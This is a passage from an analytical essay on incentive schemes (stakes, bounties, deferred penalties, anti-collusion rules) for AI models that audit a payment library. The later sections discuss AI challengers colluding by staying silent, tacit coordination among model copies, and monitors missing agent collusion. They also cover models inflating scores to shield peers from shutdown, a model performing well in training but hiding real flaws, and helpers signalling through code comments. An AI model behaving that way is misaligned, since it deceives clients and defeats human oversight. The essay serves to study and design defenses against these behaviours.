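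The helper can also choose which flaws to report. It might disclose the ones that challengers would probably find and withhold one that they have only a 5% chance of finding. The stake would then have to exceed $20 million to outweigh a $1 million gain from withholding it. The client might estimate the overall P from planted flaws, but P is a poor guide to the chance of finding a flaw that the helper withheld because it is hard to find.

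Yao and colleagues also consider deliberate cheating, but rule it out because manipulating a model's output within the tolerances would cost more than the task pays. They count only the task payment as a gain from cheating. For the payment library, the incentive to cheat comes from outside the task, and the client may not know how large it is.

### What an AI system can stake

The condition P × S > G assumes that whoever gains from the flaw also loses the stake. This is true of a human auditor who stakes her own savings, but an AI helper's stake normally belongs to the firm that operates it.

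The firm's stake can still prevent carelessness. An operator with $222,000 at risk can give the helper more computing time, have a second model repeat the audit, or hire a person to check which files the helper read. Deliberate concealment by the model is harder to deter because the operator may know no more about the flaw than the client does. A larger stake gives the operator a stronger reason to monitor the model but, like a reward paid to a challenger's operator, has no direct effect on the model.

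*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests three things an AI agent might put at risk: computing resources, its public audit record, and payments held back until somebody verifies its work. The paper leaves the design of these penalties to future work. Losing computing resources would matter to a model only if it had a use for them.

A developer can affect the model more directly by deducting training reward whenever a challenger refutes one of its reports. This should make careless reports rarer over many practice audits. But the model can still learn to leave flaws its practice challengers miss. The deduction also penalises honest misses, so the model may learn never to state that a library is free of flaws. That could be an improvement if the model explained its doubts, but not if it attached the same disclaimer to every report.

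The prospect of future work is another possible stake, but a weak one if the helper can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either preserve its reputation or cheat once and return with a new identity. A good reputation gives the agent a reason to stay honest because it brings in future business, but it also leads customers to entrust the agent with more money, so there is more to steal. Reputation fails to deter cheating if a new identity is cheap and customers soon trust it.

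The model also gives the stake needed to remove the immediate temptation to steal, ignoring future business. Suppose an agent could steal 50 cents of every dollar it handles, earns 5 cents by being honest, and can replace its identity for free. If locking up each dollar of stake costs it 2 cents, it must stake about 46 cents for every dollar it handles. Gatta and colleagues point out that the cost of locking up the stake makes honest work less profitable, so the agent has less to lose by cheating.

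Even firms that keep the same name for years may lose little future work after software they audited is hacked. In *Auditing Smart Contracts*, Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025) studied audit firms after such attacks. On average, a firm lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months, roughly a fifth of a leading firm's average share. The loss was not statistically significant at six or twelve months.

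An operator that lost a fifth of its revenue for one quarter would need quarterly revenue of about $1.1 million for the loss to equal the $222,000 stake. The true figure would be higher, because the operator would also save the cost of the audits it no longer did. Losing future work may matter even less to the model, since its developer may replace it within months anyway and nobody knows whether it cares about being used.

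### Is telling the truth a dominant strategy?

Some designers claim that stakes can guarantee honesty. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol in which an AI agent deposits a bond behind its work and anyone can challenge the result. They argue that telling the truth is "strictly dominant", meaning that it is the agent's best choice whatever everyone else does, provided that

bond > cost of demonstrating an error / probability that there is one.

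This condition makes checking profitable for challengers, but the helper may still gain by cheating. Suppose a challenger could demonstrate any flaw in the payment library for $1,000, and the chance of a flaw is 20%. A bond of just over $5,000 then meets the condition. A helper that saves $20,000 by being careless comes out ahead even if it always loses that bond. A bond meant to deter carelessness has to be compared with what the helper gains from it, as in *EigenAI*.

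Shi and Joo also use one symbol for two different probabilities. In the condition above, it is the chance that an error exists, but in the agent's expected loss, it is the chance that somebody challenges a wrong result. The first can be high while the second is zero, for example if nobody has heard of the library. A careless helper then loses nothing, so honesty is not a dominant strategy. At best it is an equilibrium, the best choice as long as enough others keep checking. The condition is also subject to the verifier's dilemma, because if agents always tell the truth, no bond is large enough to make checking worthwhile.

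The argument assumes that if a result is wrong, at least one participant can find and demonstrate the error at finite cost. This is reasonable for a computation that anyone can repeat. It was also technically true of SIKE during the decade before anyone discovered the attack. But the possibility of a challenge doesn't deter false claims if finding the error costs far more than the bond or if no challenger knows where to start.

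Shi and Joo also assume that a correct result carries no risk. That may be true, but a helper auditing the payment library can choose only how hard to look and whether to report what it finds, not whether its result is correct. Even if it looks hard and reports everything, its claim that no flaw remains is false 5% of the time. To be truthful, it would have to report that it found no flaw and thinks there is a 5% chance that one remains, and a single counterexample cannot refute that.

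The protocol allows for some of this, since Shi and Joo would limit it to tasks whose errors people can feasibly expose, and they suggest subsidising challengers where few people would otherwise look. Yet they also propose using it to audit smart contracts, where a report becomes final once it survives a challenge period. Such a report is the same kind of claim as the payment-library helper's. A bond could make these audits more careful if it is large enough and people keep searching, but it could not make truth-telling the dominant strategy.

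## Penalties for flaws found later

An operator that gets its stake back after 90 days loses nothing if a thief breaks into a shop through the payment library on day 91. The client and the operator could agree on a deferred penalty, which the operator pays if a flaw already present in version 4.2 is found within, say, five years of delivery. The money could come from a stake that a third party holds for longer, or from part of the fee that the client holds back.

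This gives people much more time to find the flaw, and many of them would never have joined a bounty round. Shops run real payments through the library every day, developers read it when they build on it, and thieves study it for ways to steal money. The client doesn't pay these people to search, but it may learn of a flaw only after somebody has exploited it.

### Bonds and delayed pay

The idea comes from the economics of law enforcement. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how to stop police officers and inspectors from taking bribes. Olken sets out their model in *Corruption Lecture*. An official who takes a bribe has a probability P of losing both the bribe and her job, and then has to work elsewhere for less. Otherwise she keeps the bribe and her wage. She stays honest if

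wage − outside wage ≥ bribe × (1 − P)/P.

If a worker is offered a $10,000 bribe and has a 10% chance of getting caught, her job must pay $90,000 more than she could earn elsewhere to deter her from taking it. This is the deterrence condition for a cheat who gets nothing when caught, except that the worker risks losing her extra pay instead of a stake.

Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job for the value of the extra pay. The official then earns only the market wage overall, but she recovers her entry fee only by keeping the job. In theory, the employer could cut monitoring to almost nothing and raise the fee to compensate. Olken objects that a high fee encourages the employer to dismiss people without cause. The payment-library client would face a similar temptation if it received forfeited stakes and could rule on flaws itself.

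Real employers spend a lot on monitoring. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) think the most plausible reasons are legal limits on penalty clauses and the harm harsh punishment does to morale. Morale may matter less when an AI does the work, but a court could still refuse to enforce a forfeit far larger than the client's loss.

Putting money at risk also seems to do little if nobody is checking. Olken's lecture includes a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospitals in Buenos Aires, where a crackdown on corrupt purchasing began in 1996. Prices fell by about 15% at first and then partly recovered. Better-paid purchasing officers got lower prices only in the later phase, when monitoring had eased but not stopped. This effect did not appear when the analysis left out changes in monitoring.

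### The present value of a long stake

Suppose the library has a flaw that surfaces at a rate of h per year, and the operator discounts future losses at a rate of d. The chance that the flaw is still hidden after t years is exp(−ht), and a dollar lost then counts as exp(−dt) dollars today. Adding up the expected losses over T years gives

value at risk today = S × h/(h + d) × (1 − exp(−(h + d)T)).

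The table uses h = 10% and d = 5%. The last column is for the operator whose careful audit costs $20,000 more and lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 5%. It shows the stake that makes careful work worthwhile if the deferred penalty is the only deterrent.

| Years held | Share of the stake at risk if a flaw exists | Minimum stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | $1.44 million |
| 5 | 35% | $379,000 |
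| 15 | 60% | $224,000 |

Fifteen years of ordinary use therefore deters carelessness about as well as a 90-day round with a 60% detection probability. Holding the stake longer has diminishing returns, because the share at risk cannot exceed h/(h + d), or two thirds. If flaws surface at only 1% a year, fifteen years puts 10% of the stake at risk.

The rate at which flaws are found is unlikely to stay constant. A working attack on qmail's flaw took fifteen years to appear, but a new AI model might expose many old flaws within weeks. This is a good reason to hold a stake for years, because a helper that hides a flaw from today's challengers would also have to hide it from every model released before the stake expires.

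The formula assumes that the operator collects 5% interest until it forfeits the stake. If the money sits idle, a five-year stake puts only 31% of its value at risk. That share peaks at 38% at eleven years and then falls, because the operator cares less about money it will not see for decades. An idle five-year stake would have to be about $435,000, and the operator would lose about $96,000 in interest, nearly five times the cost of the extra care. The operator could avoid most of that loss by depositing government bonds and keeping the interest.

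An operator that completes 50 audits a year and posts a five-year stake of $379,000 on each would eventually have about $95 million locked up in 250 stakes. A late penalty also can't undo a break-in. If thieves cause a $1 million loss, the $379,000 covers less than 40% of it, even if the whole stake goes to the client.

### Sherlock and Euler

Sherlock's cover for Euler Finance is an example of an auditor paying for a flaw discovered late. When it announced the partnership, Euler said that Sherlock had audited its smart contracts and had covered the service since the day it launched.

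A later bug fix introduced the flaw behind the March 2023 attack on Euler. In July 2022 a researcher known as Kankodu reported a different bug and received $50,000. According to The Block in *Whitehat claims a bug fix inadvertently led to the $200M Euler attack*, the fix for that bug added a function that let users donate money to Euler's reserves but did not check whether donors could still cover their debts. The attacker used the function to push one of his own positions into default and then profited from liquidating it.

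The flaw exploited in Euler Finance had been on chain for eight months (CryptoPotato, *Euler Finance flash loan exploit vulnerability remained on chain for 8 months*). A 90-day stake posted when the code went live would have been returned before the exploit. Omniscia, another of Euler's auditors, said the function was outside the scope of its own work and that an outside audit had covered it. Sherlock described its payment as compensation for a missed vulnerability, so it evidently accepted responsibility for the miss.

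Euler had up to $7 million of cover but received only $4.5 million because, as The Block reports, a policy limit tied the payment to the size of Sherlock's deposit pool. Three months earlier, Sherlock had announced in *Staking Pool Loss Due to Maple Deposit* (2022) that it expected to lose about $4 million of an $11.5 million pool because a trading firm could not repay a loan. That loss was unrelated to any audit, but it probably reduced what Euler received. Euler later recovered most of the $197 million from the attack.

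The pool's depositors bore the penalty. They were earning about 19% a year for taking the risk, and one told DL News that he had lost around 70% of his money. This is a much weaker deterrent than taking money from whoever reviewed the code. Sherlock's *Payout Flow* explains that depositors could also avoid paying anything by withdrawing during a permitted window after an attack but before the payout.

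Sherlock had also charged too little for the risk. Its annual premium was 3% of the covered amount, enough to pay one full claim per customer every 33 years, or about one every three years across a dozen customers. In the first few months of 2023, attackers hit two services that Sherlock had audited.

Sherlock (2026) now offers much less cover, with a maximum of $500,000 and no guarantee that funds will be available. The cover is optional, and Sherlock first decides whether the code qualifies. The amount then depends on how many flaws the audit found. Code with no medium or high-severity findings can get the maximum, while code with many findings may get only $1,000.

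Giving less cover to a library with more known flaws makes sense if such a library probably has more unknown ones. But an audit can also find nothing because the auditors didn't look hard. Sherlock multiplies the score by a factor for the type of audit, but an audit with no findings scores zero whatever the factor. If the same rule were applied to the payment library, a helper that skipped files could get the most cover.

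### When one stake backs many jobs

An operator could save capital by putting a single stake behind all its work, but this can weaken deterrence, as Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) show in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. They study the kind of cheating that *EigenAI* tries to deter, in which an operator secretly runs a cheaper AI model. Somebody checks a small share of the jobs, and the operator loses a fixed fraction of its remaining stake for each detected cheat.

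When the penalty is a percentage of the stake, each penalty makes the next one smaller, but careless work saves as much as before. Suppose the payment-library operator posts one stake of $1.11 million and loses 20% of it, about $222,000, when a flaw is found. Careless work raises the chance of this by nine percentage points, as in the 90-day round, so it adds $20,000 to the expected penalty and saves $20,000. After one loss, the next penalty would be only about $178,000. Careless work would then add $16,000 to the expected penalty and still save $20,000, so the operator would gain by it. A flaw missed despite careful work shrinks the stake in the same way, so bad luck can give a careful operator a reason to become careless. Requiring the operator to top up the stake after each loss would prevent this.

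Future business makes the problem worse if slashing is partial. The longer an operator expects to stay, the more jobs it can cheat on after its stake has shrunk. To deter an operator that plans to cheat on every job, the stake must exceed the one-job minimum by a factor of

1 + δ × P × a/(1 − δ),

where P is the chance that somebody checks a given job, a is the fraction slashed and δ is the value of the next day's business relative to today's. Here δ mostly reflects the chance that the operator is still in business with the client a day later. If P = 1%, a = 20% and δ = 95%, the stake must be about 4% larger.

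If an operator caught cheating loses its whole stake and the relationship ends, the threat of losing future business deters cheating instead. With the same P and δ, and a stake that just meets the one-job condition, an operator that always cheats earns 16% less in total than an honest one. But with full slashing, a single mistaken ruling takes away an honest operator's whole stake and future business.

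The size of the gap in practice is uncertain. Shang and colleagues use values of δ from 92% to 98%, but the exit rates they cite, 0.5% to 1.5% a day, imply about 98.5% to 99.5%. The stake in the example above would then have to be 13% to 40% larger.

They estimate that cheating would add 1.5% to 8% to profits in three existing systems, using a formula for stakes that only just meet the one-job condition. But they also cite stakes of 1,000 to 10,000 times the payment for a job, which would make constant cheating unprofitable at the audit rates and slashing fractions they give. The mechanism they describe is sound, but the percentages are weak evidence that these systems are vulnerable.

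They propose checking operators more often after suspicious results, slashing a larger fraction of the stake when an operator has a worse record, and keeping part of the stake at risk for a period after an operator leaves. In simulations with deliberately weak initial penalties, these changes cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. They prove that the scheme deters operators who cheat at a steady rate, but not those who vary their cheating in arbitrary ways.

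### Models that have already retired

A human auditor who missed a flaw will usually still be around five years later, but the AI model that audited the payment library may have been retired or retrained by then. If developers retire models at a steady rate, after one year on average, we add that rate to d in the discounting formula. A five-year penalty then puts only 9% of its value at risk while the model is still in use, compared with 35% for the firm. The 9% figure also assumes that the model cares about the penalty.

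A developer can still use the late discovery to train the model's successor, by giving it the old code without the repair and rewarding it for finding the flaw. This avoids the delay, because the successor gets its reward as soon as it answers. But this training does not punish the model that made the mistake, and the prospect of it could have influenced that model's audit only if the model cared how developers would train its successors.

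Waiting for real flaws also gives the developer little to train on. If 1,000 careful audits leave 50 flaws, about five will surface in the first year. A developer that rewarded every audit with no known flaw after a year would reward about 45 of the 50 misses. The flaws that surfaced would probably be among the easier ones to find, so the new model might learn least about the flaws that matter most. Clients may also refuse to share their code. Sherlock, for example, does not train AI on a client's private code unless the client explicitly agrees.

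Changes to the code make it harder to assign blame. Euler's flaw came from a repair, so a penalty on whoever audited the original contracts would have punished the wrong party. For the payment library, the referee can run the new attack on the archived machine image of version 4.2. If the attack works there, the flaw was present when the helper made its claim. If it fails, the case may still be unclear, because a later change elsewhere could have turned a harmless mistake into a dangerous one.

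Bank supervision has a similar problem. *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance*, a Cato Institute article, notes that a bank's failure has many possible causes, so an examiner who did nothing can escape blame. It proposes tying part of examiners' pay to the prices of the bank's debt and shares three to five years later. With market prices, nobody has to decide who was at fault, but a payment library has no comparable price. The article favours including some shares so that examiners do not become too cautious, as a helper might if its only incentive were a fine for missed flaws.

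### Charging the operator

The model may be gone when the flaw is found, so the obvious party to penalise is the firm that operated it. The firm chose the model, decided how much computing time to spend and kept the profit. It can also keep the logs, and the prospect of a penalty gives it a reason to test the next model on the flaws the last one missed. If the firm buys its model from a developer, it can demand better tests or switch suppliers.

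Firms can also disappear, so over five years it matters even more that a third party already holds the money. That money should be the operator's own, because Sherlock's depositors bore a loss they could have done little to prevent.

A penalty can also punish an operator for missing a flaw that nobody could have found at the time. Spending another $20,000 on checks in 2021 would almost certainly not have uncovered Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE. A rule that takes the operator's stake if a much stronger AI model finds a flaw in the payment library in 2031 may not encourage any useful care in 2026, and would then only raise the fee that a careful operator has to charge.

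The referee could address this by rerunning the original model on the archived code, with the time and instructions a careful audit would have used. If the model finds the flaw, the first audit was probably careless; if it doesn't, the operator might keep its stake. But a model that deliberately hid the flaw the first time might hide it again, and an operator should not escape a penalty by choosing a weak model. The referee should therefore also run other models that were available at the time, which is possible only if their developers have kept them.

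## Collusion between helper, challengers and referee

Rewards, stakes and deferred penalties can all fail if the people who know about a flaw agree to keep quiet. Collusion is an agreement that stops a known flaw from refuting the helper's claim, or that turns the reward into profit for the people who made the agreement. In the payment-library round it can take four forms:

- The operator pays challengers who have found a flaw to stay silent.
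- The operator challenges its own helper under another name and so recovers part of its stake.
- The helper leaves a flaw in the library for an accomplice to claim, and they share the reward.
- The operator wins over the referee, who then rejects valid reports.

Collusion does not require an explicit agreement. In Christiano's story on Arbital about two rival teams, team B may hold back criticism of a proposal that it wants the employer to accept. Team A may expect this and write proposals that team B will like.

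### Paying finders to stay silent

Suppose the operator has staked $222,000 and the client offers a $100,000 reward. A challenger who finds a flaw will want at least $100,000 to stay silent, because she could get that much by reporting it. If someone else independently finds the same flaw, he will want $100,000 too, because he could claim the whole reward once she has agreed to stay silent.

| Independent finders | Cost of their silence | Operator's gain from saving its stake |
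| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100,000 | $122,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $22,000 |
| 3 | $300,000 | −$78,000 |

If a planted flaw has attracted 46 searchers and the library also has a real flaw, there is a 10% chance that nobody finds the real one, a 50% chance that one or two people do, and a 40% chance that three or more do. An operator that could identify and pay off every finder when there are only one or two would lower P from 90% to 40%. With m = 20%, the chance of a flaw after the reward goes unclaimed would then be 13%, but a client still using P = 90% would calculate 2.4%.

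In practice the operator may not know how many finders there are. Bribing two of them saves it only $22,000, so a 10% chance that a third will report the flaw is enough to make the bribes unprofitable. Promising to pay only if the reward is still unclaimed at the deadline would leave the operator no better off, because the finders would then bear the risk and each would want about $111,000.

The operator gains more from the finders' silence if it can also sell the flaw. If a thief would pay the operator $1 million for a flaw that survives the round, the operator could afford to pay off twelve finders, as long as the finders have no buyer of their own.

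A larger stake makes bribery more attractive. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) model shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. In their model, a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer the auditor, so they conclude that shareholders should not aim for maximum deterrence, even if auditing is free. In the payment-library round, raising the stake to $500,000 while leaving the reward at $100,000 would let the operator profit from silencing four finders instead of two.

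The operator could also pay people not to search. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying a supervisor to misreport what he found. It shows that the employer can ignore payments not to search if supervision is cheap and likely to find something. A $1,000 search with a 5% chance of success hardly meets those conditions. If the client invited 46 challengers and set the reward so that they just broke even, the operator might stop them all from searching by paying each $100, for a total of $4,600. If anyone may enter, others will take their places, and the operator would have to keep paying newcomers. Open entry is less effective against bribes to finders, because a hard flaw may have only one or two finders however many people search.

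### Recovering the stake

Some schemes, such as *EigenAI*, give the challenger a share of the forfeited stake. An operator that learns of a flaw after delivering the report can then enter the round under another name and submit the flaw itself. If the share is half, the operator forfeits its $222,000 stake and gets $111,000 back. If the client also pays the $100,000 reward, its net loss is only $11,000.

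The client still learns about the flaw, but the stake no longer deters carelessness. In the earlier example, careless work saved the operator $20,000 and raised its chance of losing the stake by nine percentage points. If the operator could always file its own claim first and recover half the stake, that added risk would cost it only $10,000 on average.

The deterrent is therefore only the money the operator cannot get back. If the challenger receives half the stake, the stake must double to $444,000 to keep the deterrent at $222,000. The scheme can burn the other half or give it to the client, but must not pay it to anyone the operator might control. If the client instead burns the whole stake and pays the $100,000 reward itself, the stake must be $322,000. Hiding claims until it is too late to copy them, as Breidenbach and colleagues proposed, also helps, because the operator can then report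 only flaws it found itself.

An operator can profit by leaving a flaw for an accomplice to find if the reward exceeds the operator's stake. In the crowd model, cutting the odds of a flaw tenfold at m = 20% required a reward of $256,000. An operator could forfeit a $222,000 stake, have an accomplice collect the reward, and share the $34,000 profit. For a trusted helper with m = 5%, the same reduction would require a reward of about $1 million, and the profit would be about $800,000. An operator with no stake, as in an ordinary bug bounty, would profit from any reward.

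*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) describes both a lower and an upper limit on the auditor's reward. An agent will pay an auditor up to the amount that an honest report would cost the agent, so the employer has to match that amount. If the employer pays more, the agent and the auditor can arrange a report and share the surplus.

These limits leave no good reward when there is only one finder. To make bribing her unprofitable, the reward must be at least as large as the stake. But then an operator that challenges itself gets its whole stake back. With several independent finders, the client can satisfy both conditions:

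| Independent finders | Stake | Reward | Operator's loss if it challenges itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $444,000 | $222,000 | $222,000 |
| 3 | $333,000 | $111,000 | $222,000 |
| 4 | $296,000 | $74,000 | $222,000 |

At these values, silencing every finder costs exactly as much as losing the stake. Rewards this small would attract few searchers on their own, so the client would also need to offer a prize for finding a planted flaw. It would have to plant the flaw after the audit and trust its staff not to reveal its location.

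### Bribing the referee

Bribing the referee may cost the operator less than bribing every challenger who found the flaw, because one corrupt referee can reject all their reports. The operator could profitably pay the referee up to $222,000, however many challengers had found the flaw.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses collusion between a supervisor and the person he supervises. In one example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer examines a sample and reports how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If she can observe every payment, she can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed salary, because he then gains nothing by lying. If the worker can pay him secretly, the engineer understates the faults and the two share the gain. His reports are then worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire him.

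Tirole notes that this is an extreme case. The engineer is useful again if the owner later observes something that depends on the quality of the parts. The payment-library client could similarly hold back part of the referee's fee for several years, and keep it if a thief breaks in with a request the referee had rejected. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce secret agreements, and suggests this as a reason organisations hire outside consultants and governments move civil servants around. By this reasoning, the client should appoint a new referee for each round.

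Another solution is to hire two referees and reward each for exposing the other. In the 1996 model, the operator would have at most $222,000 for bribes, or $111,000 per referee. If one referee upholds a report with evidence and the other rejects it, the client pays the first a $120,000 bonus and fines the second $120,000. A referee who takes the bribe therefore loses money if the other is honest, and earns less than he would by exposing the other if both are corrupt. Both should therefore be honest, in which case the client never pays the bonus.

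Kofman and Lawarree point out that using two referees is less reliable if they can communicate or the game repeats. It also doubles the cost of refereeing. In their model, the client can send a second referee only occasionally, and raise the fine to compensate, if it sometimes tells the second referee that he is second and keeps the operator guessing. This fails if the client always tells referees whether they are first or second, or never does. A referee who knows that a colleague has already rejected a valid report can earn the bonus by exposing him, so he demands a larger bribe than the operator can profitably pay on top of the first.

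The model assumes that every referee sees the truth and can prove it. That is reasonable for a request that runs a command on the test machine, but not for a dispute like the one over qmail's memory limit, where two honest referees could have disagreed and one of them would have paid the fine.

Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model also includes external auditors, who are expensive but never collude, and in that model the best contract may use them at random. A program that runs the exploit comes close to an external auditor and costs almost nothing, provided the operator has no influence over whoever runs the program. For disputes that need human judgment, the client has to reward referees for refusing bribes. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, note that this is costly because the client cannot tell which auditors are honest and has to reward all of them.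 If most referees are honest anyway, it may be cheaper to accept that a few will take bribes.

### Anonymity and rewards for informers

Anonymous entry makes it harder for the operator to know whom to pay for silence. A finder can still approach the operator, but she may take the money and then report the flaw under another name. The operator can guard against this by paying only after the deadline, but it still cannot tell whether three anonymous messages come from three finders or from one person seeking three payments.

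However, anonymity also hides operators who pose as challengers to their own systems, and accomplices who claim flaws that a helper left for them. A reasonable compromise is to keep challengers' names from the operator but have the third party that holds the money verify the winner's identity before paying. This check would catch an operator's subsidiary more easily than an employee's friend.

The client could also pay for proof of an attempted bribe. A $50,000 bonus on top of the $100,000 reward raises the minimum bribe to $150,000 per finder, so bribery is profitable for the operator only if there is a single finder. To deter that bribe too, the reward and bonus must total at least $222,000. Above that amount, the operator and a friendly challenger could stage a bribe and share the profit. The client can prevent this by making the penalty for bribery larger than the penalty for a missed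 flaw, but the operator then has to deposit more money.

### Finding accomplices without risking the stake

Someone has to propose collusion first, which is risky if the other party might report it. The usual argument for slashing on blockchains relies on this risk. A validator loses its stake if it signs two conflicting versions of the ledger, and its attack succeeds only if enough others do the same. The validator must therefore, seemingly, incriminate itself before it can learn whether others will join.

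Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, prove that validators can avoid this risk by first registering their interest with a shared program, which is not an offence under the usual slashing rule. When registration closes, the program adds up the members' voting weight. If the total is too small, the plan ends and nobody loses anything. If it is large enough to control what enters the ledger, the members attack and block any attempt to slash them until they have withdrawn their stakes. A validator can therefore gain by joining but cannot lose, however small the gain is compared with the stake.

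Rewards for informers don't necessarily break up the group. Members can put down a second deposit, which they lose if anyone in the group is slashed. If each deposit is at least as large as the rewards a member could earn by betraying the others, no member profits from betrayal. The blockchain also can't just punish members for registering, because they can register anonymously and a rule based on suspicion could punish an honest validator.

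The proof describes an idealised attack. It ignores transaction fees and any fall in the currency's value after the attack, and it requires a coalition with more power than it would need to corrupt the ledger. But the weakness is real, because the validators who would lose their stakes also run the process that confiscates those stakes. Chung and Liu-Zhang conclude that protection against such a coalition must come from an outside authority, such as a court.

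In the payment-library round, a third party holds the stake, so the operator cannot block its own punishment. If the referee were a committee whose members also judged one another, they could block theirs. They could find out in advance whether enough of them were willing to reject a valid report, and reject it only if nobody was left who could punish them.

### Copies of one model as a single finder

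Three independent human finders would want $300,000 in total for their silence. Three copies of an AI model that share a goal may want only $100,000, because the client pays the reward once and it doesn't matter to them which copy wins. If the helper is another copy of the same model, they may stay silent for nothing. The firms that run the challengers would still want the reward, but they cannot claim it for a flaw their models don't report. The client should therefore count copies of one model as a single finder when it calculates the cost of bribery, even if different firms run them. This problem differs from shared blind spots because the copies have found the flaw.

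Copies may also coordinate without exchanging messages. People can do this by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies his idea to AI models. Silence may be a focal point for challengers that have found a flaw, because it requires no agreement on details.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested whether copies of a model can coordinate in games played once, without communicating, when they know the other player is a copy. In most types of two-player game, several models scored above the Nash equilibrium, the benchmark at which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They did best when both copies had to choose the same action to succeed, as they would if they were colluding by staying silent about a flaw. Larger models were not reliably better. Coordination was much weaker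 in teams, where most models scored below the benchmark once they had three actions. Staying silent is simpler than most of these games, so the poor team results are only mildly reassuring.

Training can also produce collusion. Agarwal and colleagues started their solver and auditor as copies of one model. They acknowledge that two such models may collude, and give this as a reason for setting the models' rewards jointly.

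### Would smarter AI systems collude?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, reject the whole approach of setting AI systems against each other. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It, compares the approach to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children benefit while the sociopaths fight among themselves, and the children can offer treasure to anyone who informs on a plot. But the arrangement stops working once the sociopaths can simply take the treasure.

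Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that adding AI systems mostly makes the point of failure harder to see. An AI monitor has to be clever enough to understand the tricks of the systems it watches, but not so clever that it might betray its employers too. Yudkowsky and Soares see little reason to expect good work from several AIs if people cannot get it from one. They expect the temptation to betray people to be greatest when AI systems are helping to build a superintelligence that shares human values, because AI systems with other goals would never get another chance at power.

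In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) responds to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument. He argues that realistic schemes do not depend on what the AI systems want. Developers can train many systems and keep the ones that compete hard, for example by raising compelling objections to other systems' proposals. In his view, pessimism is justified only if AI systems would cooperate against people and no behaviour that developers can check and train for would work as a safeguard. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between these two claims without establishing both.

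This response is strong for the payment library, because a program can check counterexamples and developers can therefore train challengers to find them. It is weaker when challengers move from training to real use. Christiano accepts in the same post that, above some level of ability, AI systems with very different motivations would all perform well in training, because doing so preserves their influence. A challenger could therefore compete hard in training but stay silent about a real flaw that it was motivated to preserve.

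Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, emphasises the design of the whole system. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, lists six conditions that make collusion harder. The payment-library round meets some of them better than others:

| Condition that disrupts collusion | Payment-library round |
| --- | --- |
| Many participants | Many may search, but only those who find the flaw have to collude |
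| Collusion fails unless it is complete | True of silence, since one report refutes the claim, but one corrupt referee may be enough |
| Participants differ in history and goals | Only if challengers run different models |
| Limited communication | Difficult to enforce with open entry |
| One-off decisions that others can barely observe | True of a single round, but operators and referees may meet again |
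| Participants lack shared knowledge of the situation | The rules are public, but the client can hide who is searching |

Drexler argues that developers have practical reasons to build systems this way anyway, since diverse critics catch more mistakes. He concludes that people could get trustworthy answers even from superintelligent systems that they do not trust individually. His proposal mainly concerns systems that answer questions in fixed roles. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with systems that pursue their own goals and can seize resources, and a bounty would do little to restrain those. If the AI systems cannot simply take what they want, the client can try to meet Drexler's conditions.

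### What current models do

Experiments show that models can collude and sometimes protect one another, but none of those described here offered a challenger a reward for refuting another model's claim.

*Who Else Is In?* (2026) found that AI agents can begin to collude before they know whom to trust, and monitors often missed this even when they could read the whole conversation. Like Chung and Liu-Zhang's validators, the agents can look for accomplices before there is anything clear to punish.

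In experiments described in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), warning agents that someone was watching generally made collusion between them slightly less severe. In one case, however, collusion increased significantly after researchers told an agent that they would monitor its thoughts. Some of the agents had instructions to collude, so the results are better evidence of how well warnings work than of how often models would collude unprompted.

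Models may also protect each other without being paid. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model without being given that goal. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflating scores as one way models shield others from shutdown. Of these findings, score inflation is the closest to a challenger going easy on the helper. However, the models in these tests were protecting a peer's existence, while a payment-library helper risks only its operator's money unless a failed audit also leads the developer to retire it.

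There is also some evidence that models might not collude. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) reports that AI agents in evaluations sometimes alert authorities or journalists when they find evidence of serious wrongdoing. Those evaluations concern wrongdoing in general, so they don't show that a model would report another model over a flaw in a payment library.

The client can test its challengers by planting flaws in the code. A challenger that cannot distinguish planted flaws from those the helper left can protect the helper only by leaving both kinds unreported. The client will then notice that the challenger reports fewer planted flaws than it did in practice rounds. The test fails if the helper can tell the challenger which flaws it left, so the client should give the two no way to communicate, including through comments the helper writes in the code.
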